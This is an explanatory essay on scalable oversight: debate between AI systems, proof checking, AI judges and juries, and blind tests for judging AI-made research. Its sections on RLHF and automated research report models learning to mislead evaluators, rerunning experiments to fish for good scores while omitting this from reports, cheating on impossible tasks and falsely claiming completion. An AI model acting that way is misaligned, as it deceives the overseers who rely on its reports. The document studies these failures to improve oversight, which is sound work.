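Testers can try a program on only some of its inputs, but a proof can cover all of them. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used file-compression program, into Lean and proved the new version correct for every possible input. He had not expected this to be possible yet. A commenter under *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) points out that Google and Amazon have spent more than a decade using related methods to find bugs, but that this falls short of full verification.

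A program is "correct" in this sense if it meets its specification, a formal description of what it should do. Like a definition, a specification can be badly written. One for a compression program might require only that decompressing a file always gives back the original. A program that left every file unchanged would meet this specification but save no space. A buyer of verified software should therefore ask which properties the developers proved and what they assumed about the compiler, the hardware and the software's users.

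In physics, medicine and other sciences that depend on observation, a proof checker can verify only part of a claim. Lean can check the calculation of how many neutrons a watt of ordinary deuterium fusion must produce, but not whether Pons and Fleischmann's cell was producing a watt.

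## Having opponents argue before a non-expert judge

For claims that a proof checker cannot settle, such as whether a drug works or a bridge is safe, an overseer can get someone else to look for mistakes. This helps because finding an error usually takes more skill than recognising it once someone has pointed it out. Perón would probably never have thought of firing Richter's arc without fuel, but he could have understood that when the counters still jumped, the fuel was not the cause.

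*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI system submits a large change to a program, and a second claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. The first system defends the function by citing the documentation of a library the function uses. The second replies that the company's servers run a different version of the library. A manager who could not follow the whole program can still look up which version the servers run.

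Debate builds on exchanges like this by having two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. It is one kind of scalable oversight, a set of methods meant to let weaker evaluators supervise a more capable AI.

### The rules of debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate between two AI systems as a way to train AI on questions that people cannot judge directly. Each system states an answer, and the two then take turns making short statements. The judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. Over many debates, training should favour honest answers, provided that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treated this as a hypothesis to be tested by experiment.

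"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two AI systems, Alice and Bob, answer someone who asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer, until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of either point. The debate stays short because it follows a single line of argument instead of covering everything about both places.

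A debater loses if they change their answer partway through the debate or if the opponent refutes any one of their points, however good the others are. Rival experts arguing in public, by contrast, can usually drop a bad point and move on.

Irving and colleagues tested how much it helps to make debaters commit to an answer in advance. The judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. When the pixels were random, it was right 59.4% of the time. Then two debaters that could see the whole image took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name a digit before the debate, and 74.4% when it did not. An overseer can apply the same rule to people by having each side write down exactly what it claims before the argument starts.

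### A dispute that narrows to one number

Irving and colleagues also show how a judge can settle a question about a huge number of cases by checking only one. Suppose the question is how many primes are below 1,024. The answer is 172, but Alice says 173 because she counts 1,003 as a prime.

The judge does not have to test a thousand numbers. Alice must say how many primes are in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two figures add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too. Bob says which one, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. Some of the steps look like this:

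| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,023 | 173 | 172 |
| 512 to 1,023 | 76 | 75 |
| 768 to 1,023 | 38 | 37 |
| 992 to 1,007 | 2 | 1 |
| 1,000 to 1,007 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,003 | 1 | 0 |

After ten halvings, only 1,003 is left. Alice has to say that it is prime, Bob answers that it is 17 × 59, and the judge checks by multiplying 17 by 59. A range of a billion numbers would take only about thirty halvings. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob could not have won, because every count he challenged would have been right.

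### Questioning a prover you don't trust

Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied similar exchanges, called interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover and decides whether to believe its claim. The verifier does not need to trust the prover, because a false claim has a known chance of failing each check, however the prover answers.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) applies this to a person questioning one AI. Its example is an organiser who wants to know whether a conference schedule has any conflicts. Suppose the schedule has to meet 200 requirements and breaks one of them. If the organiser picks a requirement at random and checks it against the records, the chance of finding the conflict is 1 in 200, however persuasive the AI is.

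Some random checks are much more powerful. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. Freivalds' check tests a claimed answer with about three million, and it catches a wrong one at least half the time. Running it ten times would miss a wrong answer less than once in 1,000 attempts.

But people make mistakes when checking, and Zhang and colleagues include this in their model. If a person does each of ten tests correctly 95% of the time, and any mistake makes a correct answer look wrong, a correct answer passes all ten only about 60% of the time (0.95^10).

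An opponent who has already found the conflict in the schedule can save the organiser most of this work by pointing it out. The organiser then needs to make only one comparison.

In theory, debate has a very large advantage over hearing from one AI. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to a computer that can do only fairly short calculations. If one AI presents its answer, this judge can settle questions in the class NP, whose answers come with evidence that is quick to check. With two perfect debaters, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that almost certainly contains much harder problems, such as who wins a game of Go with a limited number of moves. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the amount of the debate the judge needs to inspect grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. These results assume that the judge makes no mistakes and the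 debaters never miss a winning argument, so they cannot show how well debate works with real people.

### Experiments with human judges

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues to the judge for an assigned answer. That answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right half the time.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They judged factual claims about the disease, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Participants answered once, questioned either two AI debaters or one consultant over three rounds, then answered again. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points in both groups. Consultancy raised the sceptics' accuracy by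 5 points, so debate's advantage for them could be due to chance.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. One question was whether the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment in England, had set a record for fusion energy or had never sustained fusion. Each of 92 people read one debate between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5. The number with the right answer rose from 38 to 53, as 19 people corrected a mistake and 4 abandoned a correct answer. Among another 80 people, who questioned a consultant, the number with the right answer fell from 41 to 39, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

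| Experiment | Procedure | Judgements | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then a weighted vote | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% |

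The last row gives more weight to the votes of confident judges. A simple majority vote did almost as well, at 62.5%, a difference of only two groups. The researchers formed these groups afterwards from people who had read the same debate, so nobody has yet tested the method on new judges. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve their answers.

Debate did better than consultancy in both experiments, but 58% accuracy is a poor basis for acting. That figure comes from 92 people, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 68%. If judges are equally accurate on true and false claims, 58% accuracy means their approval has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, no better than that of laypeople who read a short description of a psychology study. The 70% accuracy in the COVID-19 experiment gives a ratio of about 2.3, which would raise a claim's chance of being true from 0.1% to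 only about 0.2%.

Judges were also too sure of themselves. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a person states and the actual outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who answered "50%" every time would have scored 0.25.

Even so, judges who were confident after a debate were right more often. In a larger pool of Carro and colleagues' judges, 61% were right after reading a debate, rising to 74% among those who rated their confidence at 75 or more. An overseer with several judges could act on their verdict when they are confident and look for other evidence when they are unsure.

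Earlier results had been mixed. In 2022, short debates failed to help people answer questions about stories they had no time to read in full. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) introduced consultancy as a comparison, and debate did better. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this work, the stories were 5,000 to 8,000 words long. Only the debaters could see them, but they could show the judge genuine quotations. In 2024, one team found that more persuasive debaters led judges to more accurate answers in this setting, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported a gain from training debaters against copies of themselves. Another team found much less benefit on tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. A quotation from a hidden story gives the judge new evidence that is known to be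 genuine. An overseer who can see the whole claim but doesn't understand it needs help with the reasoning, which is harder to provide.

### Weaker AI systems as judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so AI developers want to use a weaker AI as the judge. The experiments from 2026 gave conflicting results on whether this works.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of AI models on programming problems and visual puzzles. The stronger model in each pair proposed a solution, a second copy acted as critic, and the weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the three most capable pairs, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points on a 100-point scale, mostly because the judge stopped approving wrong solutions. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference.

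The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less for itself once the critic had spoken. Further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit beyond that of the critic's first objection. The researchers later added mathematics problems, and *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) concludes that the judge must be above a certain level of ability to benefit.

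Carro and colleagues got less encouraging results when they gave their debates to AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72% to 48%. Most of the other judges did not change significantly.

The two experiments differed in ways that probably matter. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with a correct solution, while Carro and colleagues always had one debater defend a falsehood. A judge could also test a critic's objection to a program by working through the critic's example. The debates were about scientific and technological facts that the judge either could or couldn't recall, and the larger models could already answer most of the questions, so they had little room to improve.

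In a third experiment, the debaters learned as they went along. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, rewarding it whenever a weaker AI judge accepted its solution. Without an opponent to criticise its solutions, the model learned to write wrong ones that the judge accepted, so its reward went up while its accuracy went down. With an opponent, the judge remained accurate for much longer, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the model using the correct answers.

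The critic could also learn to fool the judge. In early runs it won almost every debate by writing at great length, until the researchers limited it to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues mention another 2026 experiment in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. They think this will usually happen unless the rules restrict the debaters.

AI judges can also be swayed by an advocate's skill. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) had AI models argue legal disputes before AI judges. Depending on the judge, the strongest advocate beat the weakest in anywhere from 63% to more than 90% of cases. Debate experiments avoid this problem by having two copies of the same model argue against each other. But a company defending its product with a better AI than its critics can afford would have an advantage unrelated to the product.

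### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob beat Alice in the debate about primes because he could work out which half of the range contained her mistake, but he can't always do this. Suppose Alice claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows both debaters that the number is not prime, but it does not reveal the factors, and no publicly known method can find them in a reasonable time.

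Alice divides the possible factors, up to the square root of the number, into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. Bob knows this but doesn't know which one, so he has to guess. Nine times out of ten he challenges a true claim and loses.

A debater can mislead a non-expert judge with an obfuscated argument, a false case whose flaw neither side can easily find. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the problem in 2020, after running debates between people about counterintuitive physics questions. The dishonest side could build long, complicated arguments that the honest side could not answer briefly.

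Brown-Cohen and colleagues address this by letting Bob state probabilities instead of choosing a statement to attack. In their version, prover–estimator debate, Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator. Bob could say that each of the ten statements is 90% likely to be true. Alice must then pick one and say whether his probability is too high or too low. If she gets the direction right, her reward depends on how far off he was. She doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably pick a true statement, and Bob's 90% is then off by only 10 percentage points. If she splits that range into ten again, he can say 99% for each part and be off by 1 point. Alice therefore gains little from hiding a flaw she cannot find herself.

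Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average with a comparable amount of computing. However, the method also rejects some correct arguments. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, a few faulty studies will not change the majority, so Alice, the prover, can still win with this argument. A 100-step argument that fails if any step is wrong is much more fragile. If Bob, the estimator, gives each step an independent 99% chance of being right, the whole argument has only a 37% chance (0.99^100). Alice would then need a sturdier argument for the same conclusion, which may not exist.

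Three of the authors found and corrected a mistake in the main theorem of an earlier version of the theory. *When Debate Fails*, by Guan and Hou, reports the first full trial with trained language models. The trial ran into problems with the debaters' incentives even though the rewards closely followed the theory.

### Biased judges and diverse juries

A debater can win without a good argument if the judge tends to make a particular mistake. Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe what they want to hear, and one remedy they suggested was a majority vote among several judges.

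A majority vote helps more when the judges make different mistakes. If each judge is right 58% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 62% of the time and a majority of 101 about 95% of the time. But a debater trained to win would look for an argument that fools all the judges, and against such an argument 101 judges are no better than one.

Konstantinos Voudouris and two colleagues argued in 2026 that dishonest debaters could exploit judges' systematic errors, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. Carro and colleagues tested this with panels of seven AI judges that discussed each debate before giving a final answer. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of different models with different invented backgrounds. In panels of seven copies of one model, accuracy went from 51% to 48%. Judges in the uniform panels tended to follow the majority,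 and those in a correct minority gave in more often than those in a wrong one. The experiment changed the models and the backgrounds together, so it can't show which helped.

Combining different models does not always improve accuracy much. *SLMJury* (2026) tried every jury of three that could be made from five AI models, and had each jury mark answers as correct or incorrect. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model. The gain was small because the top models made mostly the same mistakes. Before using a jury, an overseer could test its members on cases with known answers to see whether they get the same ones wrong.

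### Asking one AI for a verdict

Most people who use AI to evaluate a claim ask one chatbot and perhaps follow up with a few questions. Zhang and colleagues point out that this has the same structure as consultancy. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, people ended up with the right answer 84% of the time when the consultant defended the truth and 37% of the time when it defended a falsehood. Of those who started with the right answer and then heard a consultant argue for the wrong one, only 49% kept it.

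A good chatbot is wrong much less than half the time on ordinary questions, so its users will do better overall than these judges did. But questioning it often won't reveal when it is wrong, and Carro and colleagues' judges were more confident after consultancy but no more accurate.

An AI asked to grade a claim instead of defending it can be too lenient. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, compared AI ratings of scientific hypotheses with those of researchers who had written papers on the same questions. The AI judges rated almost everything as fairly good, while the researchers rated weak ideas harshly. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was never above 0.35. The AI judges also rated AI-written hypotheses as more novel than the researchers' own. The study used models that are now out of date, so current ones may do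 better.

It is usually more useful to ask a second AI for the most serious error in the answer and a way to check it. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, a single objection of this kind gave most of the benefit of a full debate. The overseer should then carry out the check, or pay someone to do it, because critics also invent faults. If the critic finds nothing, the overseer can plant a few errors in similar work and see whether the critic catches them.

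## Which checks still work when an AI knows more than its evaluators

Perón could have learned the truth about Richter by asking a physicist, because many physicists knew more about fusion than Richter did. An overseer has no such expert to ask when an AI system knows more about a subject than any person. That has already happened in at least one area of mathematics, where Alpöge released the Riemann proof before he had mastered large parts of it.

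Agreement among AIs also becomes harder to interpret. A developer can run thousands of copies of one model, and if its training led one copy into a mistake, the others will probably make it too. Their agreement therefore adds as little evidence as that of the guru's followers in Goldman's example, who believe whatever the guru says.

AI systems also produce work in large quantities. A referee who spent two hours on each paper, as BMJ reviewers did, would need about 36 working weeks to read the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. And developers train AI systems partly on people's approval, which gives them practice at satisfying the people who are supposed to catch their mistakes.

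None of this matters much when a claim has an easy, direct test, such as pulling a bar of a new alloy until it breaks. The hard cases are claims that nobody can test before acting on them. AI developers face such a claim whenever they decide whether a new model is safe to release.

### When training rewards approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training adjusts the model to give more answers like the ones they rated highly. If raters sometimes approve wrong answers, training also rewards whatever made those answers convincing.

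In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment on this. They trained small models either to answer questions about long passages and argue for each answer, or to write programs. Live ratings would have cost too much, so they used an automatic score during training instead. For programs, the score was whether the code passed the two simplest tests available, because people who check code tend to try a few easy inputs. Afterwards, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question was right, and 10 students who knew programming had ten minutes to judge each program.

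| Task | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate before RLHF | Error rate after RLHF | Rise in approval of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a score based on ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% | 24.1 points |
| Reading, with a score based on general ratings of chatbots | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% | 18.3 points |

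The models barely improved at the tasks themselves. After the training, evaluators did worse than chance on the first reading task. They approved 65% of wrong answers, so even if they had approved every right answer, they would have been only about 1.5 times as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one.

Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. The reading models learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence, and the programming model wrote harder-to-read code that passed the evaluators' tests but failed others. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that examines a model's internal activity. It had spotted deliberately planted sabotage almost perfectly, but here it did no better than chance.

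The models were tiny by today's standards, and the evaluators had little time. But later work has found the same tendency with AI judges. Kenton and colleagues' model learned to write wrong solutions that a weaker judge accepted. Much stronger systems have also produced misleading reports without being specially trained to. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a better way of training a language model. When they made little progress, both repeated almost identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. Its final report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's report omitted its own.

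Repeating a run and reporting only the best result can make a useless method look good. If identical runs vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten will average about 1.5 points above the true mean.

### Choosing the argument that works

The same thing can happen with arguments. Suppose a false argument fools the overseer with probability q. If an AI has n different false arguments for the same claim and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one would work is

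1 − (1 − q)^n.

If q is 2%, a single false argument is unlikely to convince the overseer, but the chance that at least one of 100 will is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The table also gives the likelihood ratio when the overseer is convinced, assuming an honest claimant offers one argument that convinces 90% of the time.

| False arguments available | Chance that at least one works | Likelihood ratio of being convinced |
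|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 45 |
| 10 | 18% | 4.9 |
| 100 | 87% | 1.04 |
| 300 | 99.8% | 0.9 |

The AI can try all 100 on a copy of itself, or on another model that reacts as people do, and show the overseer only the one that works best. Training can have the same effect even if the AI plans nothing, because it discards the styles of argument that evaluators rejected.

A second check helps, but less than one might expect if the AI can practise on it too. If two independent checks each let through 2% of false arguments, only 0.04% get past both. The chance that at least one false argument gets past both is about 4% in 100 attempts, but 98% in 10,000.

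Overseers do better to hold one check back. A false argument that has survived selection is good at passing the checks used to select it, but probably not at passing one that played no part in training the AI or drafting the argument. If the reserved check passes 2% of false arguments and 90% of true ones, passing it still multiplies the odds that an argument is true by 45. This works only once, because if the overseer explains why an argument failed and invites a new version, the AI can practise on the reserved check too.

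### Why the Institute expects errors to go undetected

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Some developers hope to hand more of it to AI agents, with each generation helping to show that the next is safe. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, argue that this could produce convincing but disastrously wrong safety assessments, even if no AI tries to sabotage the work. They use "safety assessment" to mean an estimate of the probability that a new system is not scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden goal.

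Researchers can't safely test a powerful AI system by putting it where it could do great harm, so they study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or weaker models with deliberately planted faults. They then have to judge what the results imply about the real system, and people are often bad at judgements of this kind. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in an "aether" that carried light, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments and Einstein's theory. Physicists can correct such mistakes through later experiments, but a wrong safety assessment may lead to a catastrophe before anyone finds the error.

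Human researchers make these errors too. Bowkis and colleagues give four main reasons why errors in AI-made research should be harder to find:

- Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
- AI systems make mistakes that people would not, so reviewers don't look for them. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which gives away the purpose of the test to the model being tested.
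- Solutions for very capable systems may rest on arguments that no human can follow.
- AI agents share training data and internal parameters, so their results are more likely to be wrong together.

They also mention volume, because a larger body of research has more hidden connections and reviewers have less time for each paper.

In one of their examples, an agent produces ten papers that each suggest a new system is not scheming, but all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. To see how much this matters, suppose each paper comes out favourable 90% of the time if the system is safe and 30% if it is not. If the ten papers were independent, their combined likelihood ratio would be 3^10, or 59,049. Starting from even odds, the chance that the system is scheming would fall to about 1 in 59,000.

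Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that in this case the papers come out favourable 90% of the time whether or not the system is safe. The ratio becomes

0.9^10 / (0.9 × 0.3^10 + 0.1 × 0.9^10) ≈ 10.

The chance of scheming is then about 9%. A hundred more papers based on the same theory would barely reduce it, because the ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the chance that the theory is wrong.

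Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument and do not measure how often this happens. They cite companies' own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing a task 29% of the time. They accept that many errors of this kind are still easy to catch, but worry that nobody may notice them on harder tasks.

### Carlsmith's case for treating it as ordinary science

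A year earlier, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had taken a more hopeful view in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, which sorts research by how people evaluate it. For some research, they only have to check whether a number, such as a model's test score, went up. For what he calls normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what else it predicts. For conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, they can only think and argue, because they can't learn the answer in time.

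Carlsmith classifies research as conceptual based on how people can evaluate it rather than how deep its ideas are. Einstein's relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research because people could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

He thinks much of alignment research is normal science. In one experiment he cites, penalising a model for writing down its bad intentions hid its cheating without stopping it. Other laboratories can repeat such an experiment on other models, often within days, and they can look inside a model far more easily than a neuroscientist can look inside a brain. People have a good record of judging this kind of work, so he expects they can judge it when AI produces it. He is more worried about conceptual work, such as plans for controlling systems that do not exist yet.

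Carlsmith also separates evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it. A detective may believe a detailed, consistent alibi partly because the suspect seems incapable of inventing one. The same alibi would be poor evidence from a superintelligence, which could easily invent the details. An overseer who cannot judge the work therefore has to learn more about the system that produced it, for instance by studying its behavior on other tasks.

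Carlsmith and the Institute both think that combining the evidence into a safety assessment takes judgement that no experiment can replace. They disagree about how far further experiments can correct a wrong judgement about what a substitute shows. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can do most of the conceptual work needed to build a first trustworthy AI researcher, and that experiments, which AI can help run, will do the rest. Bowkis and colleagues think the experiments themselves require the difficult judgement, because each one studies a substitute and researchers can't safely get feedback from the real system.

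Carlsmith and the Institute seem right about different claims. Carlsmith's optimism is reasonable for claims that someone can test safely, such as "This training method also reduces cheating in a model twice the size." The Institute's warning applies where there may be no safe test, as with "This system will behave the same way once it controls real equipment." An overseer can tell which kind a claim is by asking what result would prove it wrong and whether anyone could get that result before the decision.

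### What current systems do well and badly

Researchers have recently found a way to have AI-made research judged by people who know the subject better than the AI does. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resemble the data a model was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and extra money for computing.

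Both papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but they had dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small, weak tests. They then presented the failures as findings. One agent tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

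The experiments were real and the agents supplied code to reproduce every result, so a check for fraud would have found nothing. The fault was in their conclusions. Copies of the model that reviewed the finished papers had noticed many of the same problems. They never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. One outside AI reviewer was more generous about early drafts, and both agents cited its approval in their final reports.

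The sample was only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and they had their own preferred answers. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same ways. Stronger models have appeared since.

Epoch AI has tested newer models on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded them against the requirements an employee would have to meet. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the best two models met 65% of the requirements on average. In one task, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported these empty answers as a key finding about the models. A reader could have caught the error by asking to see one of them.

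In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the grading in November with six models, and none met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower on average than Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason not to let a model grade its own work.

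Other results are much better. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with 24 human experts at designing experiments and interpreting results. A separate AI agent wrote the code, so programming skill would not affect the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert while using less than half as much computing. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models design better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly fail to choose better questions.

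An AI's track record therefore depends heavily on the task:

| Task | AI system | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Designing experiments on a given AI problem | Claude Opus 5.5 | Better than the best human expert |
| Choosing questions in political science | Newest models in November 2026 | Mostly no better than published work |
| Finding a training method as good as one in an unseen paper | GPT-5.6 Sol | 15% of the paper's improvement |
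| Answering the question behind an unpublished paper | Claude Opus 4.8 | Two rejections |
| Epoch's own work | Six models in November 2026 | None met the staff standard |

An examiner can establish an AI's track record faster than a human expert's, because the AI can answer a thousand old questions in an afternoon. But that record goes out of date with every new version of the AI. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

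### The earlier checks, one by one

| Check | What it relied on | Does that hold for an AI? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria for science | Years of conduct by a doctrine's supporters | A new model has no such history | Little use |
| Warning signs in the text | Poor work usually being poorly written | No, because polish costs nothing | Fails |
| Answers to objections | People who know little running out of answers | Rarely, because a model can answer anything fluently | Weak, though a dodged objection still counts |
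| Agreement among experts | Experts who judge separately | Not for copies of one model, and only partly for different models | Weak until someone tests for shared errors |
| Credentials and interests | Qualifications and motives that outsiders can look up | For the developer, but not for the model | Partial |
| Track record | Past answers that people can check | Yes, for the same version and kind of question | Good |
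| Costly action by people affected | People not giving up their own work or money lightly | Yes, while some of them can still judge the claim | Good |
| Peer review | Referees who know the field and authors who report honestly | Less and less | Weak |
| Comparing two of the claimant's figures | Figures that must agree if the claim is true | For honest mistakes, but a capable AI could invent figures that match | Useful |
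| Blind test | The overseer controlling the right answer | Yes, if the AI cannot recognise the test | Strong |
| Independent replication | Other people repeating the work with their own equipment | Yes, if they do not rely on the same model | Strong for results, weaker for what they mean |
| Proof assistant | A sound kernel and a statement that people understand | Yes | Strongest, for formal claims only |
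| Debate | Lies being harder to defend than to expose | Sometimes | Modest so far |

HAWK's designers acted against their own interests when they withdrew it. Their withdrawal was good evidence that the attack was real, even though an AI had done much of the work, because they understood their system well enough to judge the attack. This check is much weaker when no person understands the subject that well.

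Blind tests and proof assistants work best because neither requires the overseer to know more than the claimant. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, was actually responding to unconscious cues from his questioners. In a blind test, where the questioner didn't know the answer, he could have passed only by doing the arithmetic, however good he was at reading cues.

### Tests with answers that only the examiner knows

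An examiner can run a blind test of an AI's research ability by asking it a question whose answer the examiner knows and the AI does not. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using questions whose answers a specialist can easily judge but the overseer cannot, or questions drawn from research finished after the AI's training data ends.

Epoch's search for a better training method was a test of the second kind. The examiners compared the agents' methods with one that people had found, described in a recent paper that neither Fable 5 nor Sol had seen. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the paper's improvement, or 15% after the examiners allowed for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5 made no real improvement. An overseer who had only the agents' reports would have thought both had succeeded.

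The answer has to stay secret, which gets harder with each new model. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out before Epoch had finished its write-up, and the paper was probably in both models' training data. Astra got the highest score by reproducing part of the paper's method without citing it, so its score was mostly evidence of recall.

Carlsmith suggests testing the overseer's whole procedure in this way, not just the AI. Suppose a developer keeps recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Physicists who do not know string theory could then use the model to try to reach those results, with debate or any other aid. If they usually reach the right answer, the procedure works for people who cannot judge the answer themselves, at least in string theory.

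He also mentions training a separate model only on data from before a certain date. An examiner could train a model on text from before March 1989, show it Pons and Fleischmann's paper, and ask whether the heat came from fusion. One case would prove little, but testing the model on a hundred old claims, some of which turned out to be true, would show how well it distinguishes true claims from false ones. Training such a model would be expensive, and because there is less text from earlier decades, it would probably be weaker than the model the overseer wants to judge. Later knowledge can also get into the training data, for example through a reprint with a modern introduction.

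Any known-answer test is more informative if the examiner mixes the test questions with real ones in the same format, so that the AI cannot recognise the test questions and behave better on them. The examiner should also use many test questions. By the earlier rule of thumb, 50 right answers in a row show only that the error rate is probably below 6%, and it takes 300 to show that it is probably below 1%.

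### From questions people can check to questions they can't

A known-answer test measures how an AI does on questions that somebody can check, but the overseer wants to know how it does on a question that nobody can check. Carlsmith proposes studying how performance changes with difficulty. If people can check physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. Success on level 2 is some evidence about how the model would do on level 3.

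The inference is safest when the harder question is of the same kind. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, found that a model can do well on one kind of forecasting question and badly on another. They turned 4,760 scientific events into forecasting questions and scored six models on events that happened after the models' training data ended. When GPT-5.4 was asked which of four approaches would lead to an advance, it was right 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it was asked whether an advance would happen at all, it was right 49% of the time, compared with 57% for always answering "no".

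The two questions sound alike, so a research funder might easily have taken success on the first as evidence about the second. Current models may forecast better than these six older ones, but the gap between the two kinds of question is the reason for caution.

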